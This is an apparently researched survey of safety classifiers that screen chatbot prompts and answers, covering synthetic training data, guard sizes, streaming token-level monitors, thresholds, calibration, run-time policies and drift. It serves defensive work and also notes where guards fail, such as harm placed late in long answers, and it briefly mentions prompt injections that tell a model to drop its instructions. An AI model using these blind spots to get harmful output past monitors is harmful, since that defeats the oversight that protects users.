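Developers need synthetic examples of rare harms. IBM generated stigmatising statements. For HarmAug-Guard, a jailbroken language model wrote harmful requests, and for Shieldstral, a model rewrote harmless texts into harmful ones. Generated text is cheap to produce and can fill gaps in a dataset, but it reflects how the generating model depicts harm.

Random errors in training labels can do little damage to a classifier. When Na randomly reversed 10% of an encoder's training labels, the encoder's F1 fell from 0.830 to 0.822. With 30% reversed, it was still 0.806. Random errors partly cancel out, but real errors often follow a pattern, which Na's experiment doesn't test. For example, if annotators regularly mark one dialect as rude, the classifier will learn to do the same.

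Training texts may also be quite different from the answers that a classifier has to judge. IBM's team discovered this when it put provocative questions to several language models and compared the detectors' verdicts on the answers with those of people or reward models. The detectors had trouble with long answers, and the team traced this to the short texts in the training set. Much of the available data came from sources such as news headlines and social media posts.

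Almost every word in a headline bears on the label, but a chatbot's answer may contain one dangerous sentence among thirty harmless ones, or discuss a harm at length while declining to help with it. IBM's team therefore prioritized longer answers for the training set. They also added harmless news headlines because several detectors had flagged too much harmless text, and they report promising early results.

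Standard test sets may hide the problem of a classifier's length limit. Na's encoder matched a reasoning guard while processing at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words. Na explains that most public test texts are short or have the decisive content near the start. If a real answer runs to 1,500 words and the dangerous instructions come at the end, a classifier with that limit won't process them unless the operator splits the answer into parts.

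### Does a larger classifier do better?

GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, is the most striking case for small models. Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with six guard models that have 7 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives their F1 figures on answers for GLiGuard and four of those six models.

| Test set | GLiGuard, 0.3B | WildGuard, 7B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | Llama Guard 4, 12B | ShieldGemma, 27B |
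|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.629 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.845 | 0.642 | 0.705 | 0.425 | 0.526 |
| BeaverTails | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.866 | 0.686 | 0.676 |
| XSTest | 0.743 | 0.947 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.830 |
| Average | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.708 | 0.665 |

GLiGuard's average is second only to Qwen3Guard's, but that ranking depends heavily on the SafeRLHF set. Without it, GLiGuard averages 0.82, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both average about 0.89.

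The scoring may also be inconsistent. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their figures as macro-averaged F1, which is normally the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. Yet WildGuard's four figures are identical to those in Na's paper, which reports F1 for harmful answers only. If GLiGuard's own figures are true macro averages, the table compares two different measures.

GLiGuard's weakest result is on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Zaratiana and colleagues examined some of its mistakes on user messages and found that it reacts to individual words. It flagged "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. It also missed harmful requests set inside long fictional stories, and a request for a blog post promoting anorexia.

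Some of GLiGuard's apparent mistakes were errors in the test sets. One set labels a request to find a hit man as safe, and another labels a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that GLiGuard's true error rate is lower than its scores suggest. But they checked only cases where GLiGuard disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any cases where it agreed with a wrong label.

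GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a text of 64 tokens, about a sixteenth of the time Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version needed. At 1,024 tokens, it took 73 milliseconds against 486, making it about 6.7 times as fast. The speed-up also depends on how Qwen3Guard is run. In the same tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed about 2.3 texts a second however many it received at once, while the larger version reached 19, which suggests that the smaller one was not running properly. *RealGuard* reports only 64 milliseconds per text for the larger version, in batches of eight. That figure comes from a different set-up and isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that better use of the hardware would narrow the gap.

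Comparing different makers' models reveals little about the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data, policies and underlying language model. Comparing sizes within one family is more informative. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers, found that larger versions of the same guard were consistently better at detecting unsafe content. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports a large difference for a Chinese-language guard, whose F1 was a little over 0.8 with 1.7 billion parameters and around 0.9 with 8 billion.

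Other families gained less from increased size. In *RealGuard*'s tests on answers, Qwen3Guard's strict setting scored 0.792 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.811 with 4 billion and 0.813 with 8 billion. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains guards to handle unfamiliar kinds of input, also found only marginal improvements between these three sizes. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards across many subject areas and found that smaller ones sometimes matched or beat larger ones.

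A larger version of the same guard is likely to be somewhat more accurate, but accuracy can stop improving at a few billion parameters. The choice of underlying model can affect accuracy as much as size does. In *TRACE*, guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally outperformed guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

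## Why read the answer as well as the question, and how early can it be stopped?

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One chatbot declines but offers to help if the user is locked out of their own network. Another starts listing the steps. A classifier that reads only the question must classify both exchanges the same way.

This example comes from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 6,000 prompts to seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and collected 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and answer. Each prompt was already labelled malicious or benign in its source dataset. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, then labelled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent. As a check,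 two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs. One agreed with Gemini on 95% of them and the other on 93%, and they agreed with each other on 93%.

### Malicious questions, mostly safe answers

Only 1,535 of the answers (3.66%) were harmful, although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious. The prompt and answer labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

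Most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received safe answers. The published counts imply that a filter blocking every prompt labelled malicious would have prevented about 97% of the harmful answers, but that at least 93% of all the answers it prevented would have been safe.

Which prompts led to harmful answers also depended on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. Another 43 got harmful answers from all three Gemma models and none of the others.

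This limits what a prompt filter can do if it ignores which model will answer. A filter that blocked exactly those 509 prompts for all seven models would prevent 3,563 answers, of which 1,535 would have been harmful, so 57% of its blocks would be mistakes. An operator with a single model could fit a prompt filter to that model's failures, but would have to recheck it whenever the model changed.

The 50.46% figure should be interpreted with care because "malicious" means different things in different source datasets. In AdvBench, it means a request for something harmful, but in the deepset and xTRam1 datasets, it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions. The latter two datasets supplied 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts (84%). If an injection tells a model to drop its task and write a poem, the model can obey and produce a harmless answer even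 though the prompt was labeled correctly. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing two different properties. The differences between models are more convincing because they don't depend on the prompt labels.

In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) similarly argue that, for models that take images as well as text, guards that judge only the input end up blocking questions the model would have answered safely. Their alternative uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be harmful. It blocked fewer harmless questions than the guards they compared it with, but the refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest was still 58% to 63%.

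### What the answer adds

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested each with and without the answer. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. Random scores would give about 0.036 here, the share of test pairs that were harmful.

| Fine-tuned classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
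|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Llama Guard went from barely better than chance when it read only the prompt to the best of the five classifiers when it also read the answer. However, the comparison is unfair to the prompt-only condition, because all five were trained on complete exchanges and the prompt-only test removed half of their usual input. Given only prompts, Llama Guard flagged almost all of them at the threshold chosen for full answers.

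The other four classifiers had the same disadvantage and still scored 0.38 to 0.51 without the answer. Their gains of 0.19 to 0.31 are probably a better measure of how much the answer helps, although a classifier trained only on prompts might narrow the gap further. With the prompt alone, their precision was 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. Adding the answer raised their precision to between 0.58 and 0.64.

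### The dilemma of timing

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two options an operator has when a classifier needs the whole answer. The application can hold the answer back until the check is finished, which makes the user wait. Or it can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the classifier flags it, by which time the user may have read it.

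Early in an answer, it can be unclear whether the rest will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A classifier that stops the answer at this point may cut off a legitimate chemistry lesson, but if it waits for more text, the user may already have the first steps of the procedure.

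Mishra and colleagues tested their five classifiers on unfinished answers, giving them the first 10% of each answer, then 20%, and so on. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on full answers. Llama Guard scored about 0.78, compared with 0.885 on full answers.

The other four classifiers' percentages overstate how much the opening of an answer adds, because these classifiers had 55% to 72% of their final score before reading any of the answer. Llama Guard's result is better evidence that the opening is informative, because its score was almost zero at that point. All five were trained on complete answers, so a classifier trained on fragments might do better.

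A live system cannot apply this result directly, because nobody knows where the 30% mark is until the model has finished. The first 30% of a long answer may also contain plenty of usable instructions. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stops answers, so they can't say how many safe answers it would cut off or how much harmful text would appear before it stopped an answer. They suggest holding back the opening tokens until the first check, and still blocking outright any prompts in the most severe categories.

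Some products apply a full-answer classifier repeatedly as the text grows. Li and colleagues object that such a classifier was trained to judge complete texts and tends to flag problems late when given partial ones. Rereading everything after each 32 tokens also means processing 16,896 tokens to check a 1,024-token answer, unless the operator reuses earlier computation.

### How each token gets its training label

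A streaming classifier scores an answer token by token as the model writes it. Anthropic uses such classifiers against deliberate misuse. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0, which are also streaming classifiers. Both attach a small scoring head to a decoder, which can reuse its results for the earlier tokens and process only the new one.

Training such a classifier requires a label for every token, but most datasets have one label for the whole answer. An unsafe answer might start by explaining why phishing e-mails sound urgent, as a security course could, and then supply one ready to send. If developers labelled every token in that answer unsafe, the classifier would learn to flag such explanations in security courses too.

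For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic way to find the point where an unsafe answer turns bad:

1. Software cuts the answer off after a given token, and several language models each write a continuation from there.
2. The full-answer version of Qwen3Guard judges every completed text. The cut-off point becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
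3. A larger Qwen model judges the text up to the cut-off on its own, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
4. The first token that meets both conditions marks the boundary. This token and all later ones receive the answer's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The third step is there because a language model may continue a harmful exchange harmfully whatever the last token was. Without it, the phishing answer might count as unsafe from its first word, only because most of the continuations ended in a phishing e-mail.

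HaloGuard's developers call the boundary the "onset", meaning the first character of the passage that makes the answer unsafe. For the first round of training, a language model quoted the earliest harmful passage in each answer, and software located the quotation in the text. If two such models disagreed, the developers left the answer out. Tokens from the onset onwards count as unsafe, even if the answer opened with a refusal. In answers that begin safely, mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset count five times as much as other mistakes, so that the classifier learns when to flag an answer as well as whether to.

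Li and colleagues label individual words instead. A language model marks the harmful sentences in an answer, and software then labels the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. In "Mix the powder with sugar", taken from instructions for an explosive, "mix", "powder" and "sugar" would be labelled harmful, while "the" and "with" would not. This takes little effort for 29,000 exchanges, but it gives "sugar" the same label as "detonator". The team had tried two methods that were more precise, but both failed when they inspected the results by hand.

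### When to fire

A stream of scores still needs a rule that turns it into a decision. Stopping at the first high score would end many answers because of a single odd token, while waiting for a long run of high scores would miss a harmful answer of only two or three words. HaloGuard's rule has two parts. It fires at the first token t where

p(t) ≥ 0.975, or both p(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p(t) ≥ 0.70

Here p(t) is the estimated probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Suppose the first five scores are 0.40, 0.82, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.78. None reaches 0.975. The second is above 0.70, but the scores on either side of it are not, so the classifier does not fire until the fifth score, which is the second in a row above 0.70. A plain threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at the second token. Once the classifier has fired, later low scores do not reverse the verdict.

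Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a similar rule and fires when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many harmful tokens to allow before stopping. A higher number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful answers through.

The Qwen Team found that the streaming classifier's average F1 on English answers was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the full-answer version's, depending on the model's size. That is a small loss for getting a verdict during the answer. Annotators also marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers to test the classifier's timing. Its first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. The team had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test leaves out the answers where that sentence is hardest to identify. Timing was worse when the text included the model's reasoning before its answer,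 with the classifier catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

An early flag also lets a system repair the answer while the model is still writing it. The Qwen Team connected its classifier to CARE, a system that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens. After a flag, CARE rolls the answer back and steers the model towards a safer continuation, trying up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small Qwen model's answers that one judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The share that a second judge rated safe rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

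Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their classifier flags a harmful answer, the model has already produced some harmful tokens, which the user will see unless a buffer holds them back. They recommend a short buffer for the most severe policies. If a model writes 50 tokens a second (an illustrative speed), a 40-token buffer delays the display by 0.8 seconds.

The classifier does not have to slow the answer. HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters and takes about 24 milliseconds to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous answers. It can do this while the main model is writing the next token, so it adds a delay only if the main model takes less time than that to write a token.

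### Seeming to read the answer

A streaming classifier can score well while mostly ignoring the answer. If nearly all the harmful answers in its training data follow harmful-looking questions and are harmful from the first word, the classifier can learn to flag an answer immediately based on the question. It would then appear to detect harmful answers accurately and very early.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one question and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. To get a pair right, the classifier must flag the harmful answer and not the safe one. HaloGuard's base model, the version after the first round of training, got 13.9% of pairs right. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%.

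A classifier that judged only the question would give both answers the same verdict. The base model got some pairs right, so it must have used the answers a little. But when it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. An intermediate version had the same fault on public test sets, where 37% of its false positives came within the first three tokens, which are too few to reveal much about an answer.

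The training data explain this behaviour. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first round, 98% were harmful from the first token. The classifier had almost no examples of a safe opening followed by harm, so training did little to make it wait for more of the answer.

The same problem could inflate other results on early stopping. Li and colleagues report that their monitor, which also receives the question, reaches a macro-averaged F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of only 18% of each answer. By their counts, a classifier that called an answer harmful whenever the question was harmful would be right for 79% of their dataset. Their monitor probably does more than judge the question, but a matched-pair test would show how much of its early success comes from the question.

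### Training the classifier to read

To correct the fault, Lenin and colleagues built a second training set of 106,043 answers to target the base model's mistakes. Each safe answer is paired with an unsafe answer to the same question, similar in wording and length. About half of the unsafe answers open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The developers had a model generate the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew where the harm began.

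Two earlier attempts show why the safe and unsafe twins must match. In the first, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier began treating whole topics as safe. In the second, the twins came from different language models. Accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six public test sets rose by less than 0.002. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

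For the released version, they fine-tuned a copy of the base model on the matched answers, then averaged its weights with the original's. The averaging was necessary because, in an earlier round, the fine-tuned copy alone had an F1 of 0.691, below the base model's 0.728. The released average scored 0.836. False positives on the six test sets fell 38%, from 1,465 to 912, and recall rose from 70% to 81%.

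Some of this gain may be specific to those tests. The developers decided what kinds of training examples to write based on the base model's mistakes, some of which came from the same six test sets. They removed copies and near-copies of test items, but the classifier was still trained on the types of question in the tests. They also chose the 0.975 and 0.70 thresholds on these sets. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other, F1 was 0.833, so the thresholds explain little of the gain. That check can't correct for the choice of training examples.

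Averaging also lost some of the ability to catch harm partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the corrected copy caught 72.6% of such cases and the equal-weight average caught only 47.6%, although the average had a higher overall F1 (0.810 against 0.763). Lenin and colleagues suggest that an operator who cares most about early detection may prefer a mixture closer to the corrected copy. They report no matched-pair result for the released model, so it is unclear how often its classifications still depend on the question alone.

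## How is a classifier fitted to a particular use?

A downloaded classifier comes with its maker's threshold, categories and idea of what is harmful. An operator can change all of these. Adjusting the threshold takes the least work, and building a new classifier takes the most.

### Moving the threshold

Adjusting the threshold changes which answers the system flags, but not the classifier's weights or scores. For example, IBM's implicit-hate detector initially flagged 85% of about 5,000 harmless texts written in the style of news headlines. Achintalwar and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.7 reduced this to 22%. Because none of the texts was hateful, the test can't measure how much more hate the detector would miss at that threshold.

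To choose a threshold, an operator needs answers from its own product, labelled by people who know its rules:

1. Draw a random sample of recent answers and have people label them without seeing the scores.
2. Split the sample in half. On one half, calculate recall and the false-positive rate at each possible threshold.
3. Pick the threshold that best meets the product's needs, such as the highest recall with no more than 2% of acceptable answers flagged.
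4. Measure both rates again on the other half, because a threshold usually looks better on the examples used to choose it.

The test sample has to be large because bad answers are usually rare. If 1% of answers are bad, 2,000 random answers will contain about 20 bad ones. A classifier that catches 18 of them has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 70% and 97%. Adding bad answers from user complaints helps narrow this range. Looking for bad answers among those the classifier scores highly would inflate measured recall, since the ones it misses have low scores.

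A threshold also can't correct scores that are in the wrong order. If a joke scores higher than a threat, any threshold that lets the joke through lets the threat through too.

### Calibration

When a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.7 are bad. The operator can then work out a threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

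Suppose letting a bad answer through does nine times as much damage as blocking a good one. The threshold for blocking an answer is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. At that score, the expected damage is the same whether the system blocks the answer or lets it through. The formula gives the wrong threshold if the classifier is overconfident, because its scores aren't true probabilities.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Software groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. IBM's implicit-hate detector had an error of 0.11. Achintalwar and colleagues lowered it to 0.04 by training five copies from different random starting weights and averaging their probabilities. At a threshold of 0.7,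 the averaged detector flagged 10% of the harmless headlines instead of 22%. However, running five copies takes about five times as much computing power.

### Letting the classifier abstain

IBM also tried letting the implicit-hate detector abstain on doubtful cases, after users of its internal tool ran into many false alarms. The team used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Here the set can be "implicit hate", "not hate" or both.

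The software runs the detector on labelled examples that were not in its training data and calculates how well the correct label fits each output. It then finds a cut-off that the correct label would meet 90% of the time. For a new text, the software returns the set of labels that meet the cut-off. If both labels meet it, the detector abstains.

The detector abstained on 38% of the texts in a test set of about 4,000. The table compares its results on all the texts with its results on those on which it did not abstain.

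| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Texts it decided | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

F1 rose by three points because fewer of the detector's flags were mistakes. Recall fell slightly.

The 90% target applies to all texts, including those for which the detector's set contains both labels. Such a set always contains the correct label, so all the errors fall among the texts that the detector decided. The sets missed the correct label for 9.6% of all texts, or about 15% of those it decided.

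IBM ran this test on a public hate-speech dataset, so it doesn't show how much abstention reduced false alarms in the internal tool. The 90% target also holds only if new texts resemble the examples used to set the cut-off. Someone still has to decide what happens to the other 38%, which people could review or the system could pass to a slower, more accurate model.

### Switching categories on or off

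Some products let an administrator choose which kinds of content to block. The workplace chat service Slack has three settings for the content filters on its AI features. "Default" targets prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also targets profiling of employees, for example by performance or protected characteristics. "None" turns these filters off but leaves Slack's other protections on, including its filter for phishing links.

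Choosing a filter setting takes no labelled data, but the options are crude. Slack says its filters may block legitimate uses, such as searching for security information. An administrator who wants to allow these searches can only switch to "None", which also removes the filters for hate speech and sexual content.

A separate switch for each category would help, but categories can overlap. NVIDIA's list has both "Criminal Planning" and "Illegal Activity". If the operator of a tool for writing crime fiction turned off only the first, the classifier could still flag a burglary scene under the second.

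### Writing a policy that the classifier reads

Giving the classifier a written policy at run time gives the operator much finer control. OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier is never given the policy behind its training labels and has to infer the rules from examples. A classifier that receives the policy with every request lets the operator change the rules without retraining. The operator needs a written policy with a few examples, and a labelled test set to check that the classifier applies the policy correctly.

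gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as its system message and the text to check as the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what is safe, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The instructions should specify the exact form of the verdict, such as a single digit or the number of the broken rule, and repeat it near the end.

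OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually" in a policy, and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. The policy should also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Several policies can go into one request, but OpenAI found that each added policy lowers accuracy slightly.

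OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

Granite Guardian 4.1, IBM's guard model with 8 billion parameters, takes its policy as a criterion, which goes in a block of instructions after the conversation. It answers "yes" if the last message meets the criterion and "no" otherwise, and it can write out its reasoning first. For checking prompts, Artificial Analysis wrote a criterion that listed about a dozen harms, including weapons and fraud, and exempted educational, fictional and news content. A single criterion can therefore hold a small policy, but a "yes" without reasoning doesn't show which harm the guard found.

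*Shieldstral* divides the input into three fields: a description of the task and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the text.

### Two policies, two answers

Suppose a mental-health service and a company's security team both use the same guard. Their invented policies are:

- Mental-health service: flag an answer that (M1) encourages self-harm or describes a method, or (M2) contains a message written to deceive someone. Allow questions about the user's feelings and past self-harm.
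- Security team: flag an answer that (S1) discusses anyone's health, or (S2) contains real login details. Allow phishing e-mails written for staff training.

The table shows the verdicts that follow from the wording. An actual guard might make mistakes.

| Answer | Mental-health service | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| "You told me you hurt yourself last month. What was happening that evening?" | Allow | Flag (S1) |
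| "Here's the e-mail for Thursday's training: 'Your mailbox closes in one hour. Click here to keep it.'" | Flag (M2) | Allow |

gpt-oss-safeguard can take a whole policy and return the rule number. For Shieldstral, the operator could turn each rule into its own question, such as "Does this response contain a message written to deceive someone?" The permission to ask about past self-harm would have to go into the question about M1, because Shieldstral would not otherwise receive it.

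Both policies still have gaps. If a training e-mail includes an employee's real password, the security team's policy both forbids and allows it, so the team should add that S2 takes precedence. The mental-health policy doesn't mention medication, so it would allow "Just stop taking your tablets tonight." The guard also can't check whether the phishing e-mail is really for training, because it has access only to the conversation, where a user can lie.

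### How Shieldstral learned to answer questions

A guard trained only to separate safe text from unsafe text might flag the phishing e-mail whatever question it was given. Shieldstral's developers tried to prevent this by pairing the same text with different questions. In one example, someone encourages a friend to set a building on fire while people are asleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is about physical violence and "no" if it is about a neighbouring category. The text is dangerous in both cases, so the model has to use the question to answer correctly.

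The training set has about 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million come from public text datasets and 4.5 million include images. For the other 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts to fit one category but not a similar one, and wrote a question about each. The developers also had a language model check the public labels and removed samples where it disagreed.

The test of Shieldstral uses a new list of 52 narrow categories. Each test question comes with one text that fits its category, such as physical violence, and one that fits a neighbouring category, such as kidnapping. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and reasons before it answers.

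Shieldstral's developers built this test themselves, using much the same method as for the training data but different language models to write the texts. Ten of the test's 12 broad groups of categories had a loose counterpart in training, so it mainly measures how well the guard handles new category names and boundaries.

On a related validation set, the model trained only on public data caught 46% of violations and had an F1 of 61.1%. Adding the generated training data raised F1 to 84.4%, and averaging the weights of several versions raised it to 88.7%. But the untrained model flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, which implies that about 62% of this set should be flagged. A classifier that flagged everything would therefore have an F1 of about 77%, which is higher than that of the model trained only on public data and only about 12 points below that of the final version.

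### Independent tests of unfamiliar policies

The best evidence on unfamiliar policies comes from *SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne (2026). It tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The hardest rewrites the rules in the terms of an invented framework, so that a guard can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

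The guard must list every rule that a conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table shows how often each model got the whole list right, first with the full policy at once and then with one rule at a time.

| Model | Input | Simple rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| | One rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
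| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Full policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| | One rule | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| | One rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The scoring is harsh because one wrong rule makes the whole list count as wrong, even though an operator may only need to know whether to block the answer. Errors in the reference labels also add up across each list. Language models set these labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with them more than 90% of the time on the cases they reviewed. If a random 2% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match only about 72% of the lists for the simple policies.

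Harsh scoring doesn't explain the sharp drop on policies with exceptions, though. Zhang and colleagues also took all the rules listed as broken in either the guard's answer or the correct one, and measured what share appeared in only one of the two. For the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, this share rose from 18% on the simple policies to 52% on those with exceptions. The policies with exceptions were also longer, which may account for some of the rise.

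Checking one rule at a time helped because the test supplied each rule with the exceptions and conditions that affect it. An operator would have to organise its policy in the same way and run about 29 checks per conversation. Even then, every model failed on the invented frameworks most of the time.

Some of the mistakes would matter in any product. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied for the chatbot's own view. Models also applied exceptions because of a single matching phrase, even when the rest of the conversation showed that they did not apply. In the mental-health policy, an exception such as "unless the user's doctor has agreed" would be prone to this kind of error.

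Other guards that accept custom policies did worse. DynaGuard, checking one rule at a time, got 6.5% of the simple lists right and almost none of the other lists. Zhang and colleagues did not test Shieldstral or Granite Guardian.

*AdaGuard* (2026) reports good results for a newer guard on an easier task. A version with 4 billion parameters reached 89.3% accuracy on 1,000 examples, half of which violate the policy supplied with them. This counts only whether the guard correctly judged whether the policy was broken, so it isn't comparable with the *SafePyramid* figures.

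Operators can reduce the risk by keeping rules short and independent, and by checking rules with exceptions separately. They should still test the guard on their own policy, because a guard that handles simple rules well may not handle complicated ones well.

### Fine-tuning on local examples

An operator can also fine-tune the classifier on labelled examples from its own product. This is useful when a rule is hard to write down but violations are easy to recognise. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier fine-tuned this way on enough examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

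Training on examples from the intended use can reduce a specific kind of error. When Achintalwar and colleagues added harmless headlines to the implicit-hate detector's training data, the share of such headlines it flagged fell from 85% to 5%. They warn that the detector may have overfitted, meaning it learned these texts too closely and could still fail on other harmless ones. In the same paper, a version trained on the headlines and three other datasets flagged 32% of the headlines, so the benefit may depend on the rest of the training data.

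Fine-tuning can make a classifier worse at its old task. When Shieldstral's developers added generated examples to the training data, F1 on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. Averaging the new weights with those of two earlier models raised it to 88.0%. An operator should therefore keep a general test set as well as a local one.

Training can be fairly cheap. *Shieldstral* compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The two methods scored within one F1 point of each other on both validation sets. Labeling often costs more than training, and people may have to relabel the examples if the policy changes.

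### Building a classifier from synthetic data

If no existing classifier covers a harm and there are few real examples, an operator can have language models write the training data. The operator can then choose the categories from scratch, but needs a detailed policy and some real text whose style the models can copy.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an earlier version of Astroware's guard, which classifies only prompts. Its developers divided 46 written policies into 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million training records from them. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help getting a phishing e-mail past an employer's filter could be paired with one from an administrator who wants to know why the filter missed such an e-mail. The developers also included ordinary harmless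 prompts, because a classifier trained only on borderline cases may make mistakes on everyday text.

The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public test sets. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

Synthetic text tends to be cleaner and more uniform than what people write, and *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that this can make a classifier look more accurate than it will be in use. Its developers tried to reduce the problem by imitating the style of real prompts. An operator building an output classifier would need to imitate its own chatbot's answers instead, and should test the classifier on real answers labelled by people. The generated data will also share any gaps in the policy. If the policy doesn't forbid advice about stopping medication, for example, the training set may contain no examples of it.

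### When the traffic changes

A threshold that worked well may become wrong when the share of bad answers changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Take the hypothetical classifier from the first section, which catches 80% of bad answers and flags 4% of acceptable ones. When 5% of answers are bad, 51% of its flags are correct. If the operator switches to a better main model and only 1% of answers are bad, about 17% of its flags are correct. The scores also lose their calibration, because an answer with a score of 0.7 is now less likely to be bad.

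The kind of text a classifier receives can also change. A new main model may write longer answers, or the product may launch in another country. IBM's detector performed badly on headlines because they were unlike its training data. Achintalwar and colleagues plan to use software that detects when incoming text has become unfamiliar.

An operator can track the share of answers flagged each week and investigate any sudden change. But that share can stay steady while the classifier catches fewer bad answers and flags more good ones. To detect this, the operator has to label a fresh random sample and measure the error rates again, at regular intervals and whenever the main model changes.

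With a run-time policy, any edit to the wording can change the verdicts. OpenAI recommends testing a new policy on content before launch to find overly broad definitions. An operator can save the labelled answers from earlier checks and rerun them after each edit, relabelling any that the new wording affects.

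## How often are they wrong, and whose text suffers?

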